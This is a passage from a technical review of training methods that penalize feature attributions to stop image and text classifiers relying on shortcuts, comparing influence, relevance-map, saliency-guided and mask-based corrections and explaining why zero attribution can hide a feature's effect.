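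Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, start from a version that changes the features of a training example instead of its weight:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}})^{T} = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The factor on the right describes how each feature of $z$ affects the gradient that $z$ contributes to training. The inverse Hessian converts this into a change in the weights, and the factor on the left converts that into a change in the loss on a test example.

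Shao and colleagues dropped the left factor because test examples are not available during training. They also replaced the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. For a network with a million weights, the Hessian would have a trillion entries. Summing what remains over the weights gives one score $s_{nd}$ for feature $d$ of example $n$. This score measures how the feature affects the next training step and no longer estimates a change in any prediction.

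The penalty multiplies this score by the input gradient $g_{nd}$:

$$\lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left(A_{nd}\, s_{nd}\, g_{nd}\right)^2$$

The linear horse classifier shows one use of the product. Suppose its weight on the tag is already zero, so that it outputs 6 for a photograph with $x_1 = 3$ and the tag, and the training target is 9. With half the squared error as the loss, the tag's score $s$ is −3, because removing the tag would change how training updates the tag's weight. A penalty on $s$ alone would therefore penalize a model that already doesn't use the tag. The product is zero because the input gradient is zero.

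The mask $A$ can also take the value −1, which Shao and colleagues intend as a reward for using a feature. But the published formula squares the mask, so −1 has the same effect as 1.

On Decoy MNIST, training took 9 minutes with this penalty and 7 minutes with a penalty on input gradients, and the network needed fewer passes over the data to recover. Shao and colleagues also ran tests on photographs of horses and dogs from PASCAL VOC and on colour images of the leaves, replacing parts of the test images with random values. If the correction succeeded, accuracy should be high when the marked region is random and low when the rest of the image is.

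| Images and training | Accuracy with the marked region random (%) | Accuracy with everything else random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs, no penalty | 71 | 74 |
| Horses and dogs, input gradients | 81 | 65 |
| Horses and dogs, influence | 84 | 76 |
| Leaves, no penalty | 50 | 70 |
| Leaves, input gradients | 54 | 54 |
| Leaves, influence | 62 | 51 |

On the leaves, the influence penalty did better on both measures, but 62 per cent is not far above guessing, which is consistent with the trouble Schramowski and colleagues had with colour images. On the horses and dogs, the influence penalty gave the highest accuracy without the marked region. However, the network could also classify 76 per cent of the images correctly from that region alone, slightly more than before the correction, so it had learned to use the animals better but still used the shortcut. The penalty on input gradients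 reduced the use of the shortcut more.

Shao and colleagues also report that their penalty makes networks far more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. However, they built these examples from the influence function instead of the usual gradient, so the test favours a network trained to keep the influence function small.

*Influence Tuning* (2021) corrects text classifiers with updates based on the influence of particular training examples. In a controlled test, it removed a planted shortcut more effectively than adversarial training.

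### Moving relevance onto the object

Layer-wise relevance propagation is another way to score features. It starts with the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In its simplest form, the relevance of input $j$ is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

where $a_j$ is the value of the input, $w_{jk}$ is its weight to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $R_k$ is that unit's relevance. With inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and 1, the output is $1 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 = 5$. An output relevance of 5 therefore splits into 3 and 2. If later layers had given the unit a relevance of 10, the inputs would receive 6 and 4. In a single linear layer like this one, the relevance of an output equals the input times the gradient. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how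 researchers used the method on brain recordings, to find which part of the brain a network relied on when it distinguished imagined hand movements from foot movements.

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, penalize a related kind of map. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and attention weights determine how much information passes between them in each layer. The method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, and discards negative products. A weight of 0.4 with a gradient of 5 counts as 2, and with a gradient of −5 it counts as 0. Averaging over the layer's parallel attention heads gives a matrix $\bar A$, and the update

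$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

combines the layers, starting from the identity matrix. The final relevance of each patch is its entry in the row for the token that produces the classification.

Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, using only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. One term in the loss pushes relevance on the background towards 0, and another, with a much smaller weight, pushes relevance on the object towards 1. A third raises the network's confidence in whichever class it already predicts. The masks separating object from background came either from people or from an automatic method for locating objects.

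They measured accuracy on several test sets whose images differ from the training images. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, ObjectNet shows objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and one part of the synthetic SI-Score collection shows rotated objects. These are the results, in per cent, for ViT-B, one of the seven networks.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Rotated objects |
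|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 | 39.1 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 81.9 | 18.9 | 38.1 | 41.9 |
| Relevance, human masks | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 | 46.2 |
| Relevance, automatic masks | 80.4 | 23.0 | 40.8 | 44.8 |

Across all seven networks, fine-tuning with human masks raised accuracy by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 points on ObjectNet, and lowered it by 0.8 points on ImageNet. In the three networks where Chefer and colleagues compared the classes, accuracy on the shifted test sets rose about as much for classes absent from the fine-tuning images as for classes included in them.

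These gains are evidence, independent of the relevance maps, that the models' behaviour changed. They don't isolate the effect of the background, because the test images differ from ImageNet in several ways. Replacing the background behind the same object would be a more specific test. Chefer and colleagues also checked the maps by removing parts of images, and report that the maps remained faithful after fine-tuning.

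It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the choice of attribution. When Chefer and colleagues penalized the last layer's attention weights, which they consider an unfaithful explanation, ViT-B still reached 21.7 per cent on ImageNet-A and kept about 70 per cent of the full gain. The third term in the loss also contributes, since training on the correct labels instead of the network's own predictions gave 21.5 per cent. The penalty on input gradients also used the correct labels, so the attribution method alone doesn't explain its lower score.

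### Six corrections compared

Friedrich and colleagues compared six corrections on the same datasets, including penalties on contextual decomposition scores and on Shao and colleagues' influence scores. One method, HINT, rewards high Grad-CAM scores on the relevant region instead of penalizing scores elsewhere. The methods differed most clearly on the clothing pictures with squares. The last three columns give the activation inside the square according to three attribution methods, so lower is better. All figures are in per cent.

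| Correction | Test accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.4 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Counterexamples | 87.7 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |
| Penalty on influence | 87.6 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 78.6 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 76.7 | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
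| Reward on the relevant region | 58.2 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |

The squares are random in the test images, so a network that relies on them loses accuracy. Judged by Grad-CAM, the network trained with the Grad-CAM penalty looks the least dependent on the square, yet it was about 11 percentage points less accurate than the one trained with input gradients. Ranking the corrections by LIME, which was not used in any of the training losses, gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The two orders agreed less closely on Decoy MNIST, where the corrected networks all scored between 96 and 100 per cent.

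Friedrich and colleagues then replaced the correct masks with arbitrary ones. On Decoy MNIST, the penalty on contextual decomposition raised accuracy by 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so almost none of its benefit depended on the masks marking the square's location. The influence penalty lowered accuracy by 22.1 points with arbitrary masks. These two penalties were also the only methods that failed to correct a network that had already learned the shortcut. The influence penalty needed clipping to stop its gradients from exploding.

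No correction improved accuracy on photographs of skin lesions. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced the Grad-CAM score on the coloured patches from 35.2 to 0.9 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 88.4 per cent. Friedrich and colleagues count such reductions as an improvement in the explanations. But the same numbers would appear if the penalty had changed only the heat maps, and the experiment didn't test the model on photographs with the patches edited. The maps were still useful, because after the correction they highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible shortcut that the researchers hadn't known about.

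### Scoring regions by removing them

The region scores that Chen and colleagues penalize are themselves tests of behaviour. For a set $S$ of the 50 regions in an image, the score is

$$F(S) = p(y \mid \text{only } S \text{ visible}) + 1 - p(y \mid S \text{ hidden})$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of the correct class. If a patch of grass alone gives "horse" a probability of 0.7, and hiding the grass lowers the probability from its original value to 0.4, the grass scores $0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3$. A greedy search builds the ranking by adding the region that raises $F$ most, up to ten regions.

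The ranking has no gradient, so training treats it as fixed and adjusts the probabilities. Penalizing the grass trains the network to give "horse" a lower probability when only grass is visible and a higher one when the grass is hidden. This resembles training on counterexamples, and the network can't lower the penalty without changing its output on the edited images. The network could still treat images with hidden regions differently from complete photographs with a new background.

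To save computation, Chen and colleagues apply the penalty only every tenth training step, and only to images that the network already classifies correctly with a probability above 0.75. They tested the penalty on two image collections, with three networks for each. The table gives accuracy on ordinary validation images, in per cent. Its middle column shows the better of two controls that used the same masks to remove or replace backgrounds but did not use attribution.

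| Images and network | Ordinary fine-tuning | Better background control | Subset penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 73.1 |

The penalty always did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but changing the backgrounds did better than the penalty in half of the comparisons. Much of the benefit on Saliency-Bench therefore seems to come from the masks. Accuracy on ordinary images doesn't depend on the attribution method, but it can't show whether the model relies less on the background, because the model can still use the usual backgrounds to classify those images.

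Chen and colleagues also trained an agent to operate Android apps, with the correct button as the annotated region. With the penalty, it clicked successfully in 89.2 per cent of test tasks, compared with 84.6 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, 86.2 per cent when training blurred or masked the rest of the screen, and 87.7 per cent with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct clicks. Each figure comes from a single training run. The percentages match 58, 55, 56 and 57 successes out of 65, so the gap between the penalty and reinforcement learning may be a single task.

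## Saliency-guided training: cleaner attributions without annotations

The corrections for leaves, digits and photographs all required a mask marking which part of the image mattered, but most datasets have labels and no masks. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) tried to get cleaner attributions from the labels alone. They started from the fact that input gradients are noisy and can fluctuate sharply when the input barely changes. They argued that if the gradients described the model faithfully, irrelevant features would score close to zero.

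### Masking the lowest-ranked features

Saliency-guided training adds four operations to each training step:

1. Compute the input gradient and rank the features by it.
2. Make a copy $\tilde{x}$ of the input with the lowest-ranked features replaced.
3. Run the network on both versions.
4. Add a penalty on the difference between the two predictions.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\, f(\tilde{x})\big), \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

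where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two sets of class probabilities agree. Ismail and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ throughout. They masked half the pixels of an image and 60 to 80 per cent of the words of a text. A masked pixel gets a random value from its normal range, and a masked word becomes a copy of the last high-ranking word before it, which worked better than deleting it.

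Suppose a classifier's logit for "horse" is $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 0.1x_4$, and all four features equal 1. The logit is 1.6 and the probability of "horse" is 0.832. The logit's gradient with respect to each feature is that feature's weight, so the third and fourth features have the gradients smallest in magnitude. If the random replacement is 0 for both, the logit falls to 1, the probability falls to 0.731 and the penalty is 0.029. The table shows one step of gradient descent on the penalty alone, with a learning rate of 1.

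| Feature | Original value | Masked copy | Weight | Penalty's gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.017 | 2.017 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.017 | −0.983 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.084 | 0.416 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.016 |

The step shrinks the two small weights and barely changes the others. It needs no second derivative because the input gradient only decides which features to mask. The penalty compares outputs, so ordinary backpropagation gives its gradient. Weights of 0.5 and −0.5 on the masked features would also bring the penalty to zero with these replacements, but different random values at the next step would make it nonzero again.

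Saliency-guided training avoids second derivatives but is still slower than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, one pass over the data took 75 seconds instead of 24, and memory use doubled. Training needed 124 passes instead of 118, so it took about 3.3 times as long in total. Starting from a network that had already finished ordinary training reduced the 124 passes to 70. Ross and Doshi-Velez, using different networks, found that a gradient penalty made each batch take slightly more than twice as long.

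### Results on images, text and time series

Ismail and colleagues found that saliency-guided training had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 99.3 per cent on MNIST and from 92.0 to 91.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. It rose from 96.6 to 96.9 per cent on photographs of 260 bird species, and rose slightly on three text tasks. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *SaliencyDecor*, measured a larger drop when they reran the method on CIFAR-10, from 94.6 to 92.8 per cent.

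The gradient maps became cleaner. Most pixels scored near zero, far below the highest-scoring ones, which were mostly on the object. To check whether the network depended on those pixels, Ismail and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from MNIST images step by step, replaced them with black and recorded the accuracy. A steep fall means the removed pixels mattered. The area under the accuracy curve was 3,360 for the ordinary network and 1,818 for the guided one, or 46 per cent less. Accuracy also fell faster for the guided network when they ranked pixels with other gradient-based methods. In Karkehabadi and colleagues' version of the test, guided training reduced the area by only 17 per cent. Their own method, which also discourages correlations among the network's internal features, reduced it by 31 per cent and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 95.1 per cent.

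For text, the tests were comprehensiveness, the drop in predicted probability when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only those words are kept. The table gives both scores for words ranked by input gradient, and its last column gives sufficiency for words ranked at random.

| Task | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, guided | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, guided | Sufficiency, random |
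|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

Lower sufficiency scores are better, so only the film review results give clear support. On the other two tasks, randomly chosen words preserved the prediction better than the top-ranked ones, with or without guided training.

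Ismail and colleagues tested time-series models on ten synthetic datasets in which they knew which values carried the signal. They measured how much better than chance each attribution ranking was at identifying those values. With guided training, the advantage in precision rose from 0.233 to 0.291 for a convolutional network scored with integrated gradients, but fell from 0.061 to 0.044 for a transformer. In a separate test, an ordinary LSTM's attributions highlighted the signal mainly when it came late in the series, and guided training removed this bias.

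### Whether removal tests favour masked training

Guided training trains a network to make the same prediction when only the top-ranked features are intact, which is almost what the sufficiency test measures. The improvement in sufficiency on film reviews is therefore weak evidence.

Removing the *top* features is a different test, since guided training never does this, but the result depends on how widely a model spreads its reliance across features as well as on the quality of the ranking. For example, input gradients exactly describe two linear models with weights (2, 2, 2) and (6, 0, 0). On an input of three ones, removing the top feature lowers the first model's output by 2 and the second's by 6, so the second model's explanation looks better only because the model relies on a single feature. The steeper fall on MNIST is therefore good evidence that the guided network relies on fewer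 pixels, but not clear evidence that its gradients have become more faithful.

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show that such comparisons between models can mislead. They took already-trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers of toxic comments from a public benchmark. The two had nearly the same F1 score. They then masked the top-ranked words one at a time until the prediction changed. It never changed for 9 per cent of comments with BERT and 86 per cent with RoBERTa. Most of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment seldom makes it toxic, so RoBERTa's stability was arguably desirable. Crothers and colleagues conclude that removal tests can compare attribution methods on one model, but not the interpretability of different models.

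The values that replace removed pixels also affect the results. Ismail and colleagues ran their MNIST test on an ordinary network with black replacement pixels, with replacement pixels of average brightness, and with retraining after each removal. The curves differed, and they concluded that the test is unreliable unless one knows what an uninformative feature looks like. They knew this for MNIST, where it is the black background, but not for photographs, so they did not run the test on photographs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that results also depend on the size of the removed pieces and on whether one tracks the predicted or true class.

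A network trained on damaged inputs could also react to them differently from one trained only on intact inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that masked texts consistently resemble a language model's training data only if its fine-tuning included masking. On MNIST, this difference probably works against the guided network, because training on half-random images should help it stay accurate when pixels are missing. Its accuracy still fell faster.

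### Smaller gradients and straighter functions

Ross and Doshi-Velez use the classical double backpropagation loss, a uniform penalty on input gradients that also needs no masks. Ross compares this to ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights of a linear model. Ross and Doshi-Velez object to cleaning up maps by averaging, as integrated gradients and SmoothGrad do, because this may hide background pixels that the network is sensitive to. They prefer to change the network until its raw gradients are readable.

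The gradients on images of digits and house numbers looked smoother, but Ross and Doshi-Velez make no quantitative claim about them. Their better evidence comes from adversarial examples. They altered images until each network classified them as a chosen wrong digit, then asked 11 people what the images showed. For handwritten digits, people judged the mistake reasonable in 42 per cent of cases for the penalized network and 26 per cent for an ordinary one. For house numbers, the figures were 82 and 63 per cent. With so few people, neither difference was statistically significant at the usual level. The results still suggest that fooling the penalized network required changes that a person would recognize as part of a digit.

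LIME's scores are only as good as the fit of its linear model to the network's outputs, so *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) instead penalizes a poor fit. At each training step, the method samples points around an input, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there and penalizes the average squared error. Suppose that three evenly spaced points have outputs of 0, 0 and 3. The best straight line misses them by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5. The method penalizes curvature but not steepness, so outputs of −30, 0 and 30, which lie on a straight line, have no penalty.

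On seven regression datasets, the penalty lowered the error of LIME's linear fit on test data by 28 to 97 per cent, while the models' predictions were similar or better. To test whether the explanations had become more useful, Plumb and colleagues asked people to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, guided by LIME's scores. The 54 participants whose results they kept needed an average of 8.0 changes with the penalized model and 11.5 with the ordinary one. This tests fidelity directly, because each change shows whether the output moves as the explanation implies. It can't show whether the model used sensible features, because participants couldn't see the features' names.

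They distinguish the *quality* of an explanation, which their penalty targets, from its *content*, which Ross and colleagues' masks target. But the penalty can change the content too. One variable in the housing data is the share of residents whom the dataset classes as "lower status". On five examples, the penalty raised the size of LIME's coefficient for this variable from 0.18–0.28 to 0.43–0.47, although nobody had asked for a model that relied on it more.

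### Sparse gradients from adversarial training

Adversarial training also produces cleaner saliency maps, although its purpose is robustness. It trains a network on inputs slightly altered to cause errors. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, attribute the cleaner maps to the usual limit on these alterations, which lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$. In a linear model with weights $w$, the worst such alteration shifts the output by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, so training against it resembles penalizing the sum of the absolute gradients.

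Penalizing a sum of absolute values favours sparse solutions. Suppose a linear score has to reach 6 on an input whose two features are 3 and 2. Minimizing the sum of the absolute weights gives (2, 0), which uses only the stronger feature, while minimizing the sum of their squares gives about (1.38, 0.92), which uses both. A uniform penalty on squared gradients, like Ross and Doshi-Velez's, therefore does not favour solutions that use few features.

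Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They replace adversarial training with a closely related objective that penalizes how far the output can move within the perturbation budget around each training example. They call this penalty total variation, but it differs from the smoothness prior on neighbouring pixels' attributions. As the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible prediction loss. Among such classifiers, it has the smallest combination of average absolute gradient and a measure of complexity. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks.

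They also trained such networks to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. They measured sparsity with the Hoyer score, which is 0 if all gradient components have the same magnitude and 1 if only one is nonzero.

| Training | Hoyer score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without a penalty on the weights | about 0.12 |
| Adversarial | 0.20 |
| Total variation penalty | 0.22 |

These scores are still low. If they cover all 3,072 colour values of an image, pure noise from a normal distribution would score about 0.21. The gradients became sparser, but not strictly sparse. Adversarial training also moved most gradient components close to zero in deeper networks trained on ImageNet, but very few were exactly zero. As the theory predicts, attacks that limited the total squared change did not raise the score on CIFAR-10.

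A two-dimensional example shows that the sparsity may reveal little about the data. Lunk and colleagues assigned the labels in a central square by coin flip, so no boundary there was better than another. The ordinary network drew a jagged boundary that followed the noise. With the total variation penalty, parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, meaning the classifier used one feature at a time there. A map of its gradients would correctly show this, but the preference for single features came from the penalty, not the labels.

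### Masks that the network learns

A ready-made segmentation network can supply masks without human annotation. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such masks are often imprecise, because a general-purpose network has no information about which object the label refers to. In one example, the mask for an image of dogs mostly covers the surroundings.

Their method, ALIGN, trains a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. The masker outputs a soft mask $M(x)$ with values between 0 and 1 and minimizes

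$$\Big(f_y\big(x \odot M(x)\big) - f_y\big(x \odot (1-M(x))\big) - 1\Big)^2$$

where $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The loss is lowest when the classifier is certain of the class from the masked-in region alone and finds no trace of it in the rest. Two further terms favour small and smooth masks. The training code alternates between the two networks, and the classifier's own loss penalizes the difference between its Grad-CAM map and the current mask.

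Hong and colleagues tested the masks on four photograph collections that share five classes. The table gives percentage accuracy when training and test images came from the same collection.

| Masks in the penalty | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| Ready-made segmentation | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Learned | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

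Ready-made masks gave lower accuracy than no masks on all four datasets, which supports the concern about imprecise masks. The learned masks improved accuracy on three, though the gain on Caltech101 was negligible.

Testing on a different collection reveals more about shortcuts, because backgrounds and camera habits change. Over the 12 possible pairs of training and test collections, average accuracy was 64.6 per cent with ordinary training, 65.9 with ALIGN and 63.4 with saliency-guided training. ALIGN did worse than ordinary training in four pairs, and saliency-guided training did worse in five. The largest losses from saliency-guided training, between 5 and 10 points, came when networks trained on Caltech101 were tested on the other three collections.

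### A clean map of a shortcut

All of these methods take their information about which features matter from the model itself or from a general preference for simple functions, so they cannot distinguish a horse from a source tag. The linear horse classifier, $2x_1 + 3x_2$, has a larger gradient on the tag (3) than on the shape (2) in every photograph. Saliency-guided training that masked one of the two features would therefore always mask the shape and push its weight towards zero. The prediction loss would counteract this, since most horse photographs have no tag, but the penalty would still favour relying on the tag.

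The other methods would not correct it either. Plumb and colleagues' penalty is zero for this classifier, because a linear model matches it perfectly. A uniform gradient penalty would shrink both weights regardless of which feature is intended. ALIGN's masker selects a small region that makes the classifier confident, so on a tagged photograph it could select the tag, which is smaller than the horse. Hong and colleagues' theoretical results assume that the mask has already separated the object from the background.

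Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that smoother gradients are unlikely to cure every case of Clever Hans behaviour. Cleaner maps could help a person find such cases, since a bright corner is easier to notice in a clean map than in a noisy one. That person would then have to judge whether the feature is legitimate, as the expert does in find-another-explanation, and if it isn't, could mask it in another round of training.

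## Why a feature with zero attribution can still affect the output

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that in a linear model, there is no real difference between a feature's gradient and the effect of switching the feature off. The two can differ in a deep network.

A network is locally insensitive to a feature if tiny changes to that feature at the training examples leave the output unchanged. It is globally insensitive if no change within the feature's range affects the output. A penalty on input gradients trains for local insensitivity, but making a classifier ignore a source tag requires global insensitivity.

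The table shows the results of applying two attribution methods to three small functions. Integrated gradients uses an all-zero baseline. In the last row, $x_2$ equals $x_3$ on every example in the data.

| Function | Feature | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Drop in output when the feature is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3s^2 - 2s^3$ at $s = 1$ | $s$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $2ab - b$ at $(1, 1)$ | $b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
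| $2x_1 + 3x_3$ | $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A function that is flat at every example

Suppose a model's output includes the term $3s^2 - 2s^3$, where $s$ is 1 if an image contains a shortcut and 0 otherwise. Adding the shortcut raises the output by 1. But the term's derivative is $6s(1-s)$, which is zero at both values, so a penalty on the gradient with respect to $s$ is zero on every training image. The derivative reaches its maximum of 1.5 at $s = 0.5$, a value that no image has.

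Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated saturation with a similar function, $1 - \mathrm{relu}(1-x)$, which is flat from $x = 1$ onwards. They require an attribution method to give a feature a nonzero score if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the outputs differ. Integrated gradients meet this requirement and give the shortcut a score of $\int_0^1 6\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1$, which equals its effect. On images without the shortcut, they still give it a score of zero, as they did for the source tag.

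A function that is flat at both ends and rises in between must curve. If its second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size, the slope at a distance $d$ from a flat end is at most $Md$, and the total change between two flat ends one unit apart is at most $M/4$. A rise of 1 therefore needs a second derivative of at least 4, and the example's reaches 6. Forcing the whole network to be smooth would rule out such functions, but it would also restrict how the network uses the features it should rely on.

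### Effects that cancel along the path

In $f = 2ab - b$, the effect of $b$ depends on $a$. Adding $b$ raises the output by 1 if $a = 1$ and lowers it by 1 if $a = 0$. At $(1,1)$ the output is 1, and removing $b$ takes it to 0. Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ follow the diagonal, on which both features equal $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_b = \int_0^1 (2\alpha - 1)\,d\alpha = 0, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_a = \int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 1$$

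The negative effect of $b$ over the first half of the path cancels its positive effect over the second half. SHAP also gives $b$ a score of zero, because it averages the effect of adding $b$ before $a$ (−1) and after $a$ (+1). *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows more generally that a feature can matter to a prediction and still have an exact Shapley value of zero.

The input gradient of $b$ at $(1,1)$ is 1, so a gradient penalty would detect this feature. A penalty that samples points on the path and squares each gradient before averaging would also detect it, since the mean of $(2\alpha-1)^2$ is one third.

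*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such failures are not limited to special functions. Its theorems cover attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Any model class about as flexible as ordinary neural networks contains infinitely many pairs of models that share an attribution but respond in arbitrarily different ways to changes near the example.

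If a model has a single feature, completeness fixes that feature's attribution at $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. The attribution is therefore zero whenever the model gives the same output at $x$ and $x'$, even if a small change to the feature at $x$ would change the output. Theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues show that models with misleading attributions exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Researchers have, however, trained models to produce harmless-looking attributions without changing their behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and recording the output, which they found can work better than more complex attribution methods.

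### Ignoring an input and ignoring its information

The linear horse classifier scores a photograph as $2x_1 + 3x_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 if the source tag is present. Suppose every tagged photograph also has a thin white border, and no other photograph does. If $x_3$ is 1 when the border is present, then $2x_1 + 3x_3$ gives the same output on every photograph in the collection. A penalty on the tag's attribution can therefore move all the weight from the tag to the border without raising the prediction loss.

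The tag's attribution of zero is then correct, because pasting the tag alone onto a picture of a Ferrari has no effect. But the classifier still recognizes horses by the photograph's source, and pasting the tag and border together would raise the score by 3, as before. The classifier now gets the information that the tag carries from the border. To remove that information, the designer would have to mask the border as well, or find photographs whose source does not predict the label.

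*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values that can disagree about whether a feature gets zero attribution. Both measure how the expected output changes as features become known. The interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational version fills them in with values that the known features make likely. For a tagged photograph, if the tag is unrelated to shape, the interventional version gives the border 2.4 and the tag 0, and the observational version gives each of them 1.2.

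In one experiment, a linear model predicted whether people would die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not their body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no importance, while observational values gave it some because it correlates with the features the model used. A model can depend in the same implicit way on a sensitive attribute that its designers deliberately left out.

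Penalizing an observational attribution would discourage use of the border too, but it would also penalize legitimate features that correlate with the shortcut, such as the shape of the horse in the horse photographs.

A feature can substitute for another without being an exact copy of it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) made images of urban and country cars with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. Each matched the label in 95 per cent of the training images, independently of the other. An ordinary network lost 14.6 percentage points of accuracy when only the background was misleading and 11.3 when only the object was. Resampling the training images to break the link between background and label removed the loss from misleading backgrounds, but the loss from misleading objects rose to 36.4 points. Correcting only for the object raised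 the loss from misleading backgrounds to 60.2 points.

None of the methods in that study penalizes attributions, but a network trained with a mask that covered only the background could still make the same substitution. When the researchers supplied labels for both shortcuts, the best method reduced both losses to about 2 points or less.

### Straight at the data, curved in between

Heo and colleagues illustrated the difference between local and global insensitivity with a two-dimensional example. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points and penalized its gradient with respect to the vertical coordinate, which the network was supposed to ignore. An ideal boundary would be vertical. The trained boundary was nearly vertical beside every training point but curved elsewhere, so moving a point far enough up or down could change its class. Adding a strong penalty on the network's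 weights straightened the boundary.

They analysed the same situation with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. The length scale $\theta$ sets how quickly this similarity fades with distance. For two inputs one unit apart along one feature, the correlation between outputs is $\exp(-1/(2\theta^2))$, which is 0.0003 for a length scale of 0.25 and 0.97 for a length scale of 4. With a short length scale, a zero slope at a training point gives almost no information about the function one unit away.

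The first theorem assumes two features, of which the second is the shortcut, and a function fitted to the labels with the extra condition that its slope along the shortcut is zero at every training point. Both length scales have the same Gamma prior, and $r$ is the prior mean of $1/\theta^2$. If the shortcut changes by $\delta$, then

$$f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; 2\delta r\,\Theta\big(x_1^2 x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2 x_2^5\big)$$

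where $\Theta$ hides constants. Heo and colleagues conclude that the change stays small only if $r$ is small, which makes the function smooth along both features. In a neural network, a penalty on the weights is similarly indiscriminate.

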